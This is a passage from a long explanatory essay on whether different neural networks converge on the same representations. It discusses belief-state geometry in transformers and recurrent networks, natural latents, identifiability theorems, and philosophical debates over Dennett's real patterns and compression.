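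The periods also depend on how people write numbers. Networks trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16 they learned no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits addition modulo 10 or 15 into smaller independent problems because each number is a product of two different primes. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way. Decimal notation is therefore a major reason that language models agree on a period of 10.

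### Updating a belief about a hidden state

Hidden Markov processes are a richer test, because a good predictor has to track a state it never observes. Like Someya and colleagues' random automata, such a process moves between states and emits symbols with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the symbols. One such process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, a, b and c. With one choice of settings, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. State 1 then emits a with probability 0.6 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2. State 2 favours b in the same way, and state 3 favours c.

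An observer who knows these rules starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. After an a, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the next symbol is b, the observer first allows for a possible change of state, then multiplies each probability by the chance that the state would emit b, and divides the results by their total, 0.304, so that they add up to 1.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
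|---|---|---|---|
| After a | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Allow for a change of state | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Multiply by the chance of b | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Divide by the total | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The order of the symbols matters. After b and then a, the first two probabilities in the last row would change places.

Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Longer sequences keep adding points, and in Mess3 these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The process therefore has three hidden states but infinitely many possible beliefs about them, and each belief determines the probability of every possible continuation.

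The probabilities for the next symbol often contain less information than an observer's belief about the hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who joins midway and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and the two are equally likely. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the symbol after it is certain to be 0 only if the observer saw 01.

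A recurrent network has to preserve such distinctions in its state, but a transformer, which keeps the earlier tokens, could in principle compute only the next symbol's probabilities at each position. To test whether a trained transformer preserves the distinctions anyway, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct beliefs. For Mess3, the map reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the sequences worked nearly as well on the rest, but the fit failed when they randomly reassigned the beliefs to other sequences.

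In Mess3, every belief implies different probabilities for the next symbol, so any network that predicts well must distinguish the beliefs. A process that emits two random bits, followed by a bit indicating whether they differ, is a better test because many of its 36 beliefs share next-symbol probabilities. The distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances between the transformer's internal representations, compared with 31% for the distances between next-symbol probabilities. The researchers had to combine all the layers to see this, apparently because the last layer had discarded distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next symbol.

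### The same geometry in recurrent networks

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) repeated the test with transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks and GRUs, a simplified relative of the LSTM. All four types learned the belief geometry. For the transformer and the LSTM, the angles between pairs of correct beliefs explained at least 99% of the variation in the angles recovered from the activations. Networks with random weights gave poor fits, so the geometry came from training.

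No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate their other processes. One of these processes emits four symbols, and two numbers capture everything in its past that matters for its future. The two numbers describe the state of a qubit, the basic unit of quantum computing, although the data and the networks are ordinary. Both the transformer and the LSTM represented these numbers. A conventional approximation based on the last three symbols fitted the networks' activations much worse, explaining 42% to 56% of the variation in angles.

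The process has no finite description in terms of hidden states, but it has a very short one in terms of continuous vectors. Both architectures, like other neural networks, use continuous vectors, and both learned the short description. This suggests that their agreement comes partly from the structure of the process and partly from this shared feature.

Riechers and colleagues fitted a separate linear map for each network, so the networks may still arrange the same beliefs differently, as Mamba and the transformers did with texts.

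Large language models may form such beliefs without special training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes found the geometry of these beliefs in Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, when its prompt contained only a sequence from a hidden Markov process. For every process except Mess3, the model's activations predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-symbol probabilities did.

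### Distortions left by attention

In the belief update above, each belief depends on the one before. Attention processes all positions in parallel, adding up a contribution from each earlier token. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what a single attention layer can do under this restriction. The layer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, calculated as if the others had never occurred.

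In the example, an a by itself changes the probabilities from 1/3 each to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a correction of +0.267, −0.133 and −0.133. With these settings, a correction shrinks to 55% of its size at every step, because the state may have changed since. When the b arrives, the a contributes +0.147, −0.073 and −0.073, and the b contributes −0.133, +0.267 and −0.133. Adding both to 1/3 gives 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127, while the correct belief is 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171. The sum is slightly wrong because it ignores how the effect of each symbol depends on the others. After three a's in a row, the sum gives state 1 a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.79.

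Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in trained single-layer transformers. The attention weights hardly depended on the symbols and fell by the predicted factor with each step back. After attention, the activations formed the distorted fractal that the formula predicts. The small fully connected network that follows then stretched and compressed this fractal into the correct geometry. The formula was most accurate when the symbols gave moderate evidence about the state, and less accurate when they were highly informative.

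Some settings of Mess3 are harder for attention. If the process changes state so often that remaining in the same state is the least likely outcome, a symbol that indicates state 1 is evidence against state 1 at the next step and weak evidence for it at the step after. A symbol's influence therefore alternates in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one attention head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well. In transformers with two heads, one head supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the network learned the full geometry. A recurrent network doesn't have this restriction, because the weights that update its state can be negative.

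Riechers and colleagues expect such differences in method to affect how networks behave on unfamiliar data, even when their representations agree on familiar data. The one transformer tested in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tracked the uncertainty of an exact observer of a hidden Markov process on sequences of 20 symbols, and stayed close to it on sequences 2.5 times as long. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers failed a similar test with running totals, but the tasks probably explain much of the difference. In many hidden Markov processes the influence of old symbols fades, so a network can discard them with little loss, but every number in a running total continues to matter.

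## Whether a pattern is real if only some observers can compress it

Researchers can check a network against the rule behind modular addition or Mess3, but nobody has such a rule for photographs. Shuffling the pixels harms a convolutional network but not a fully connected one, and we can't tell from either result which patterns the shuffled copies really contain. Philosophers who define real patterns by compression face the same kind of disagreement, though usually in examples with two people rather than two networks.

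### Dennett's two gamblers

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy series of black and white bars. Jones bets on the plain bars and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that fails only 5% of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that nobody could get rich by betting on an illusion, and that a simple rule leaves time for more bets. Dennett accepts both patterns as real.

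Part of this disagreement depends on the amount of data. By the coin formula, Jones needs about 0.91 bits per dot to list the exceptions and Brown needs about 0.29. If Brown's rule takes 600 more bits to describe than the bars do, Jones's total description is shorter for a frame of 900 dots, but Brown's is shorter for frames of more than about 955 dots.

More data wouldn't always settle which pattern is real. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, and sometimes predict different choices. Both are right often enough to win money betting on their predictions, and both dismiss their failures as noise. Neither can find any order in the other's successes that would improve their own predictions. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns discernible in the noisy world", with no deeper fact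 that would make only one of them correct. An observer may choose between such patterns, but choosing a pattern doesn't make it real. Astrologers also see patterns in events, for example, but Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them.

Dennett takes his test for a pattern from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if the shortest algorithm that specifies it to a computer is about as long as the series. Dennett doesn't say which computer, although the choice could determine whether the bars in his noisier frames count as a pattern. This problem affects the bets less because they concern dots that nobody has seen yet, and a language doctored to print one frame with a one-bit program doesn't help predict the next frame.

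### Perspectives and redundant patterns

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases. It must also give a more economical description than the bit map, and no simpler real pattern may make it redundant. The pattern must be projectible "from a perspective that physics tells us could be physically occupied" (quoted in McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, 2026).

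One such perspective is enough, so a pattern can be real even if some observers can't use it. If a convolutional network predicts the labels of new photographs from their local structure, that structure is projectible for at least one physical device, even if other networks can't use it. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman explains that the definition refers to perspectives because the agents who use a theory can't include a complete description of themselves in it. He also holds that what exists depends on scale. Pressure, volume and temperature describe a gas of some 10²³ particles fairly well, but a few particles in a vast space are nothing like a gas, even though the particles still exist.

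Ladyman and Ross measure simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. This makes their account more dependent on the choice of machine than Dennett's. Under the invariance theorem, switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but it can change the depth by much more because an interpreter adds steps throughout the computation.

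Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, use Kolmogorov complexity instead and argue that the redundancy test doesn't work. In their example, a dataset D consists of 600 megabytes of random digits followed by an exact copy. Given the first 200 megabytes, A₁, a program needs only about 400 megabytes to output D instead of 600, so A₁ is a real pattern. Adding 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to A₁ produces Q. The noise is superfluous, but Q still passes the test because nothing shorter than Q can reproduce the whole of D.

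Their own definition uses the conditional complexity K(D|P), the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it receives P as an extra input. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In other words, Q adds nothing to P, and P is simpler. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and isn't dispensable for that dataset. It needn't account for all the data. For example, biologists study stretches of DNA in which G follows C unusually often, although knowing where these stretches are isn't enough to reconstruct the genome. Two observers who compress the same data differently can therefore both have found real patterns, unless one pattern is simpler and contains everything relevant in the other.

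Suñé and Martínez acknowledge that Kolmogorov complexity, K, depends on the programming language, but reply that the choice of language changes it by at most a constant. This is a good reply for their example, where 200 megabytes, or 1.6 billion bits, is large compared with the constant. But their definition requires an exact equality, and changing the language can break it by shifting the values a bit or two. To guard against this, they would have to ignore differences of up to twice the invariance constant, and then the bars in Dennett's noisier frames would count as adding nothing.

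The choice of language can also determine which of two closely matched patterns makes the other dispensable. For example, swapping all the 0s and 1s in A₁ gives a string with the same information about D and almost exactly the same complexity. The definition treats the two strings as separate patterns, though it seems more sensible to call them one pattern written in two ways.

They also concede that anyone can make a random string count as real by creating a dataset of two copies of it, so they limit the definition to datasets from actual research. Doctored languages cause the same problem, and the definition is less well protected against them. They rely on the view that a small enough universal machine introduces only a negligible bias, but this view fails for data as small as Dennett's frames.

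### The complexity of an interpretation

With a sufficiently contrived interpretation, we can read almost any pattern into almost any object. In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) addresses this problem for the question of which computation a physical system performs. An interpretation maps the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to things we could do to the system. It must also be right about what would have happened with other inputs. Millhouse ranks interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity and prefers the simplest. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse's later paper *Really Real Patterns* (2021) extends the idea to patterns in general, so that the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real it is likely to be.

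Turning a frame of pure noise into five clean bars would take a list of about 900 bits saying which dots to flip, so the bars would come entirely from that list. Only a few lines of code are needed to turn Dennett's hexadecimal digits back into dots. Unshuffling the photographs takes a list of about 8,800 bits, but the same list works for all 60,000 images. By this standard, the collection keeps nearly all its patterns after the shuffle, and the convolutional network's lower accuracy reflects a limitation of the network.

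But the complexity of an interpretation also depends on the language. If a language's built-in image format lists pixels in the shuffled order, the original photographs need the list instead. The two languages differ by about 8,800 bits, as much as the interpretations do, so we can't use the invariance theorem to decide which collection needs interpreting. Goodman's green and grue raise the same difficulty. We have a good reason to prefer the original order, since its neighbouring pixels record light from neighbouring directions, but that reason comes from optics rather than program length.

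### McAllister's case for accepting every pattern

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross all want to exclude some patterns, but McAllister argues that nobody has a criterion for doing so. We can write any dataset E as any string A of the same length plus a remainder. Scientists often find several useful patterns in one dataset this way. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers find an ellipsoid about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys that differ in height by up to 150 metres because gravity is uneven, and local differences of a fraction of a metre caused by tides, currents and weather.

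McAllister doesn't think compression can identify which patterns have causes, because the savings also depend on the noise. If we kept the cause of a real pattern but changed everything else that affects the measurements, a bogus pattern could describe the new data more briefly. He also rejects projectibility as a test. Any pattern is present in new data with some amount of noise, so calling it unreal when the noise exceeds a certain level makes reality depend on an arbitrary threshold. He concludes that all patterns are equally real, since the world produced the whole dataset and must therefore have produced every component of it. On this view, Jones and Brown are both right, and so are any two networks. The argument doesn't compare code lengths, so it doesn't rely on the invariance theorem.

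The last step of the argument is doubtful. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees, we can write this as 13 plus 7, but it doesn't follow that anything in the room caused the 13. The room's temperature determines the sum, but we can choose any first number and adjust the second to match.

McAllister's objection to compression is stronger, but it concerns causes, while Dennett asks what is in the data. Dennett denies that the noisiest of his six frames contains bars, even though the same program printed all six. McAllister's chapter appears in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). Millhouse, one of the editors, recalls in the book that Dennett planned to respond to every chapter but died before he could.

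### Common sense as one learner's compression

Gładziejewski applies Dennett's idea to how people come to believe in ordinary objects and selves. On his account, the brain predicts its sensory input and revises its internal model to reduce the errors, in effect searching for a short description of the input. He measures length using the two-part description under a particular coding scheme, rather than Kolmogorov complexity. If the model's length is minus the logarithm of its prior probability, the model that gives the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data.

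The invariance theorem doesn't cover this version, because a coding scheme for a limited class of models isn't a universal language. In his 16-bit example, repeating an eight-digit block took 10 bits in total and repeating "01" took 12. A learner that assigned eight-digit blocks a lower prior probability might need 13 bits for the block instead of 8, which would raise the total to 15, so it would choose "01". The two learners would agree only after seeing more data of the same kind.

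Gładziejewski sets aside the question of which patterns are best. He insists that how well a program describes a regularity does not depend on the observer, although the observer's aims and limits affect which description is worth using. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one by one, while an anteater treats an ant-infested area as a single supply of food, and neither animal is mistaken.

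According to Gładziejewski, such models get structure right, meaning the relations among the inferred causes of sensory input. He argues that claims about these relations can be true of the world as it appears to us even if a sceptic is right about what lies behind the appearances. This would explain how the bird and the anteater can both be correct, but it gives no way to choose between two learners that infer different structures from the same input.

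### Relativism

A relativist accepts these disagreements and says that a pattern is real only relative to some observer's way of describing the data. *Scientific Phenomena and Patterns in Data* (Ströing 2018) defends the related view that which patterns scientists regard as phenomena depends on their shared background assumptions and on what they can sense and work out. Ströing accuses Dennett of letting human interests create reality, and structural realists such as Ladyman and Ross of assuming that reality neatly fits our ways of describing it.

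Observers make mistakes about patterns, which is a problem for relativism. A gambler who sees a trend in fair coin tosses won't profit from it, even if the gambler's way of describing the tosses includes one. When Zhang and Louis shuffled their training and test images independently, both kinds of network did little better than chance, and no change in an observer's interests would have improved their accuracy.

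A relativist can reply that failed predictions count against a description by the observer's own standards, and that observers can still choose among many successful descriptions. Ströing's view is compatible with this reply because he is explaining how scientists select phenomena. But under this reply, only the importance of a pattern is relative. Whether a given observer's predictions succeed is an ordinary fact, and a relativist who accepts this disagrees little with the next view.

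### Compressibility as a relation

On the relational view, a pattern is compressible only relative to a learner, just as a substance is soluble only relative to a liquid. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and both facts are objective. Similarly, Bornschein and colleagues' convolutional network saves about 134,000 bits on the CIFAR-10 labels when given the original photographs, and by the earlier rough estimate it would save about 91,000 when given shuffled ones. Anyone with the same network, training procedure and data can check these figures.

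Dennett's example of chess players fits this view well. Experts who glance at a position from a real game can recall it very accurately, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both kinds of position equally hard. The experts' advantage therefore depends on both the experts and the position.

The relational view seems to count too many things as patterns. Even the million coin tosses built into Müller's doctored machine are compressible for some learner. If every dataset has a pattern relative to some learner, we learn nothing about a dataset by saying that it has one.

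The best reply is to require that the learner be chosen before anyone sees the data. Because short codes are scarce in every description language, a learner chosen this way has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 bits or more on fair coin tosses. With a thousand such learners, the chance that any of them succeeds is still below one in a thousand. Müller's machine avoids this limit only because he built it after the tosses, and it would save nothing on the next million tosses.

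This calculation needs no invariance theorem and works for a few hundred bits of data, where the theorem is weakest. When a learner fixed in advance saves many bits, we can be confident that the data aren't random, but when it saves none, another learner might still find a pattern. The relational view therefore doesn't make patterns depend on what anyone believes, although it offers no way to rank them without reference to a learner.

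Two workshop papers from 2026 apply related ideas to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence but does not accept the Platonic conclusion. It emphasises relations among the inputs. Similarity scores compare how networks arrange the same items, and in Huh and colleagues' proof, the networks converge on how often observations occur together. The mathematics does not require an ideal object behind these frequencies.

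The paper draws instead on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and treats categories as useful compressions whose members share overlapping resemblances. Human practices, within physical limits, link images to words. Because those practices change, the representation that networks converge on should change too. Networks trained on pictures and captions from 1980, for example, would place telephones close to cords and walls, while networks trained on recent ones would place them close to pockets and cameras.

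*The Concept of Representation in ML* questions how the word "representation" is used. Engineers use it for internal encodings that help a network learn. In the philosophy of mind, it usually means a state that is about something and can be wrong about it. The paper argues that discussions of convergence sometimes shift from the engineering meaning to the philosophical one, and that similarity between networks isn't enough to support strong metaphysical conclusions. Claims about code length don't depend on the philosophical meaning, because a network can compress photographs of cats whether or not any of its states are about cats.

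### Patterns that survive a change of language

Realists usually want a pattern's reality to depend on more than one learner and one dataset. Ladyman argues that scientists commit to an object when it shows up in several independent ways. Some physicists who had doubted that atoms exist were persuaded when very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. A realist about patterns could similarly accept only patterns that shorten the data in every description language.

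If a pattern is real only when every universal language can compress it, then no finite dataset contains a real pattern. Suppose that in one language a 0 followed by any string prints that string, and every other program must begin with a billion 1s and a 0 before its instructions. This language is universal, but it can't shorten any dataset of less than a billion bits. To rule it out as unreasonable, we have to say what makes a language reasonable, and Leike and Hutter found no way to do that without choosing a reference machine.

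A realist can answer by treating robustness as a matter of degree. If a pattern saves s bits in language A, it still saves something in every language that has an interpreter for A shorter than s bits. The million tosses of the 90% coin save about 530,000 bits, so that pattern survives a switch to any language with an interpreter of 500,000 bits. The bars in a frame with 25% noise save fewer than 170 bits, so they don't survive an interpreter of that length. If a pattern continues through new data, its savings keep growing, and it eventually survives the switch to any particular language. An isolated coincidence doesn't, because its savings stop growing. This is a code-length justification for Ladyman and Ross's demand for projectibility.

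This reasoning doesn't carry over to neural networks, because many can't run an interpreter for one another. A recurrent network whose state is too small to hold a random text needs extra bits to encode the text when it is repeated, and the total excess grows with each such text. If a pattern had to help every network compress data to count as real, exact repetition would not count, even though anyone can confirm it by comparing the two halves. The realist could exclude learners with too little memory, but would then need to say how much is enough, which depends on the length of the repetition.

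## What agreement between learners shows about the world

A realist about patterns could require only that many different networks, rather than all networks, find a pattern. On this argument, a feature that many learners find independently belongs to the world and not to any one learner. The detectors for heads and hands found in both ResNets and vision transformers are candidates for such features.

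Agreement between learners is evidence in the same way as agreement between witnesses. Suppose a feature is an artefact, and each of five networks has a 10% chance of learning it. If those chances are independent, all five learn it in one case in 100,000, so agreement is strong evidence that the feature is not an artefact. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that something the networks share, such as their training data, produces the artefact in all of them. They then agree on it at least 5% of the time, and adding fifty more networks trained on the same data doesn't lower that figure. The argument therefore assumes that the learners differ enough and that nothing else they have in common explains the agreement.

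### What today's networks have in common

Convolutional, attention-based and recurrent networks differ in their wiring, but nearly all of them learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained this way with networks evolved through an open-ended search. Both kinds produced exactly the same image, but the evolved networks came close to representing it as independent factors, while the trained networks' internal representations were fragmented and tangled. Producing a single image is a simple task, and harder tasks might leave less room for such differences. Even so, a feature shared by all networks trained by gradient descent may come partly from the training method.

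Most large networks also learn from similar data. Photographs show what people chose to photograph, and text describes what people thought worth writing down. A vision model and a language model can both learn about cars because people photograph cars and write about them. The networks could therefore be converging on this human record rather than on reality. Data from satellites and medical scanners would broaden the record, but people also designed those instruments and decided where to point them.

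Fu and colleagues found a period of ten in the number embeddings of every type of model, and its real-world cause is how people write numbers. Labels can also make models agree, since any accurate ImageNet classifier has to separate the same thousand classes that people picked. Even Pythia and Mamba, one of the better-controlled pairs, share a tokenizer.

However, some patterns in the data come from the world rather than from the people who collected the data. Thunder follows lightning whether or not anyone writes about it, and a network that missed this would need more bits to encode stories about storms. The shared-data objection therefore doesn't rule out that networks learn about the world, but it does mean that we can't tell the world's contribution from the collectors' until we change how the data are collected.

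### Natural latents

Another approach is to ask when two learners must share a concept, whatever their internal design. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this for two idealised learners, Alice and Bob. Both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and give every combination of them the same probability. Each learner explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent, a variable that neither of them observes directly, and the two latents may be completely different. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

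- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose two envelopes each contain a card. The cards are either both red or both blue, and each has its own random number. The colour is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and the numbers are unrelated. By the theorem, Alice's natural latent is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Bob might keep track of the whole first card, for example, and we could work out the colour from that. His latent must include everything the two cards have in common, and that includes their colour.

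Only natural latents have this guarantee. X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation on their own, so Bob could use either as his latent. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and we toss it 1,000 times and then another 1,000. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. The more common side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side, compared with 1 bit when nothing is known. Similarly, temperature is approximately natural in a gas at equilibrium, because any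 sizeable region gives almost the same estimate of it and distant regions are nearly independent once we know it.

Natural latents don't always exist. When they do, the theorem shows that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not that a short program or a linear probe can compute one from the other. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. The left and right halves of a photograph have much less in common than two random halves of its pixels, so these two divisions can lead to different latents.

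The assumption that learners make identical predictions is the hardest to meet with finite data. Li and Merrill's transformer and recurrent network had almost the same average loss but different losses on repeated phrases, even though exact repetition has an obvious natural latent, the repeated text itself. A recurrent network whose state is too small to hold that text can't satisfy the mediation condition or match a transformer's predictions.

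Learners can also disagree about latents when their predictions are very close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post on the theory, discusses this weakness. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits each. Alice is certain that they are identical. Bob thinks there is a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are identical and otherwise expects them to be unrelated. If they are identical, Bob's code for the pair is at most 50 bits longer than Alice's million-bit code. But Alice's natural latent is the entire string, while Bob hardly needs a latent at all, because in his model the strings share less than a billionth of a bit of information on average.

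More data would settle this disagreement, since comparing the first 60 bits of the two strings would convince Bob. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers another partial remedy. It proves that if a latent stays approximately natural when we change the weights in a mixture like Bob's, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. Bob's empty latent does not stay approximately natural, because it explains nothing once identical strings become likely.

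### When equal predictions force equal representations

Identifiability theorems give a more specific guarantee, though only for a network's last layer. Most classifiers and language models turn an input x into a vector f(x), and give each output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where g(y) is a learned vector for that output. For any output y and a fixed reference output y₀,

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

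If two networks assign exactly the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both. When f(x) has M numbers, M different outputs give M linear equations. Solving them shows that f(x) = A f′(x), where f′ belongs to the other network and the matrix A is the same for every input. This requires vectors that span all M dimensions. A language model such as GPT-2 can easily meet this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

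The derivation doesn't depend on how a network computes f, so it applies to both a transformer and a state-space model if they predict the same tokens and their last layers have the same width. The two models can still arrange inputs differently, because a linear map can change which inputs are closest together. Gabriel and colleagues found something similar in Mamba. Inputs had different nearest neighbours in its final layer than in those of the transformers, but a linear map translated its final layer well into theirs.

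*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantee disappears when the predictions are only nearly equal. In its construction, two networks place the inputs for each class in a separate cluster but arrange the clusters in different orders. As the vectors g(y) get longer, both networks become nearly certain of the right class. The order of the clusters then affects only which wrong class gets a probability of one in a million and which gets one in a billion. Code length hardly depends on such tiny probabilities, but the equations above use their logarithms.

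In one example, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 dimensions reduced the average KL divergence between the two networks' predictions from 0.89 nats to 0.0001. The correlation between their representations stayed close to zero.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 twice on CIFAR-10, with only two numbers in its last layer. Trucks ended up between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the two networks' predictions differed by about 1.1 nats per image. Nearly equal losses therefore don't imply similar predictions, which is a more basic problem than the one in the theorem. On small artificial tasks, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations.

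*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if two networks' logits are close enough, a linear map approximately relates their representations. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the network converts them into probabilities. But ordinary training minimises code length, and two networks can be very close on that measure while their logits remain far apart.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

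Networks that agree in their last layer might also have to agree in earlier layers. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that they must if they have no redundant units, and that they agree more on harder tasks because fewer solutions exist. The argument uses each unit's non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a graph of its output has a kink at zero.

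A linear map that loses no information can't remove a kink. If such maps relate two networks both before and after a layer of these units, the kinks must occur for the same inputs. Each unit whose kink affects the next layer must therefore match a unit in the other network that computes the same thing, apart from scale. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of such units a layer needs to solve it. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must have matches. If the layer has 1,000 units, at least 60% are guaranteed to match for a task that needs 600 units, but only 2% for a task that needs 20.

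Another theorem shows that if neither of two networks has redundant units, a linear match between their last layers is enough to guarantee that the units in the layer before also match. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn. The theorem does not cover some exceptional settings of the weights, but weights drawn at random would almost never take those values.

Real networks match only approximately, and the mismatch can grow with each layer back. If it could double at every layer, the bound on the squared error would be about a million times as large ten layers back. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these growth factors for actual networks. They also leave open whether trained networks are free of redundancy and whether training tends towards the exceptional weights.

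The theory fits some of the disagreements between networks. Networks found different internal solutions to two easy tasks, drawing a single image and adding two numbers modulo 59. Yamins and Nayebi also cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks with different random starts more alike but their weights less alike.

The main theorems compare networks made of the same kind of layer, so they don't imply that a convolutional network and a vision transformer must agree. They also assume that both networks solve the same task, and people choose the task. If two networks agree because ImageNet is hard, they agree on what it takes to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes.

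### Models compared on galaxies

Astronomers can measure galaxies without neural networks, so their measurements provide an independent check on what the networks learn. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models, with 15 million to 28 billion weights, using images from several telescopes and spectra, which record a galaxy's light at each wavelength. Only one of the image models had trained mainly on galaxies.

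Linear probes tested how well each model predicted three properties of 45,000 galaxies: redshift (a guide to distance), the total mass of the stars, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. Larger models tended to predict these better, and models that predicted them better also tended to agree more with the other models about which galaxies are alike. After a correction for chance, the correlation between accuracy and average neighbour overlap was 0.46 when accuracy was measured on one telescope's images and 0.43 when it was measured on another's. CKA showed no clear trend.

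One test compared image models with a model of spectra. Neither type of model had processed the other's type of data, yet the image models that recovered more physics shared more neighbours with the spectrum model. This is a good partial answer to the shared-data objection, because photographs of everyday objects and galaxy spectra have almost nothing in common as data.

The study is a weaker test of architecture because ten of its eleven model families are transformers and only one, ConvNeXt V2, is a convolutional network. Borrell and colleagues took 21 pairs of a ConvNeXt V2 and a vision transformer and removed from their representations the directions that the probes had used. This lowered the similarity in every pair, whereas removing random directions did not. The physical properties therefore account for some of the agreement between the convolutional networks and the transformers.

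The DINOv3 family went against the trend. Its smaller models were trained to imitate its largest one, and the bigger they were, the more they resembled that model and the less they resembled other families. Similarity rose with size in only 9 of 27 comparisons, and the later tests excluded DINOv3. A network's training target can evidently outweigh any general tendency towards a shared representation.

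The models also agreed on a link between mass and redshift that comes mostly from how telescopes select galaxies. In the models' representations, the direction of greater mass pointed partly the same way as the direction of greater redshift. Telescopes detect distant, high-redshift galaxies only if they are very bright, and those tend to be massive. The probes learned from the same biased sample, so the alignment may have come from them and not from the models. Either way, more agreement between models would not have exposed the bias, which astronomers recognise because they know how telescopes select galaxies.

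### A limit shared by three architectures

Networks with different architectures can also fail at the same point. In *Data-Driven Learnability Transition of Measurement-Induced Entanglement*, Qian and Wang (2025) simulated random quantum circuits and measured all but two of the qubits. A network had to predict the joint state of those two from the measurement results, without information about the circuit. Circuit depth here is the number of random two-qubit operations divided by the number of qubits.

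The amount of data a transformer needed grew slowly with the number of qubits below a circuit depth of about 1.5, and exponentially above it. Qian and Wang then replaced the transformer with an LSTM that reads the measurements in both directions, and with a fully connected network. In circuits of 20 qubits, the uncertainty of all three networks rose above the threshold for success at essentially the same depth. At a depth of 0.5, more data brought every network's uncertainty below that threshold, while at a depth of 2 it levelled off far above. The transformer was the most accurate throughout, so architecture affected accuracy but not the depth at which learning failed.

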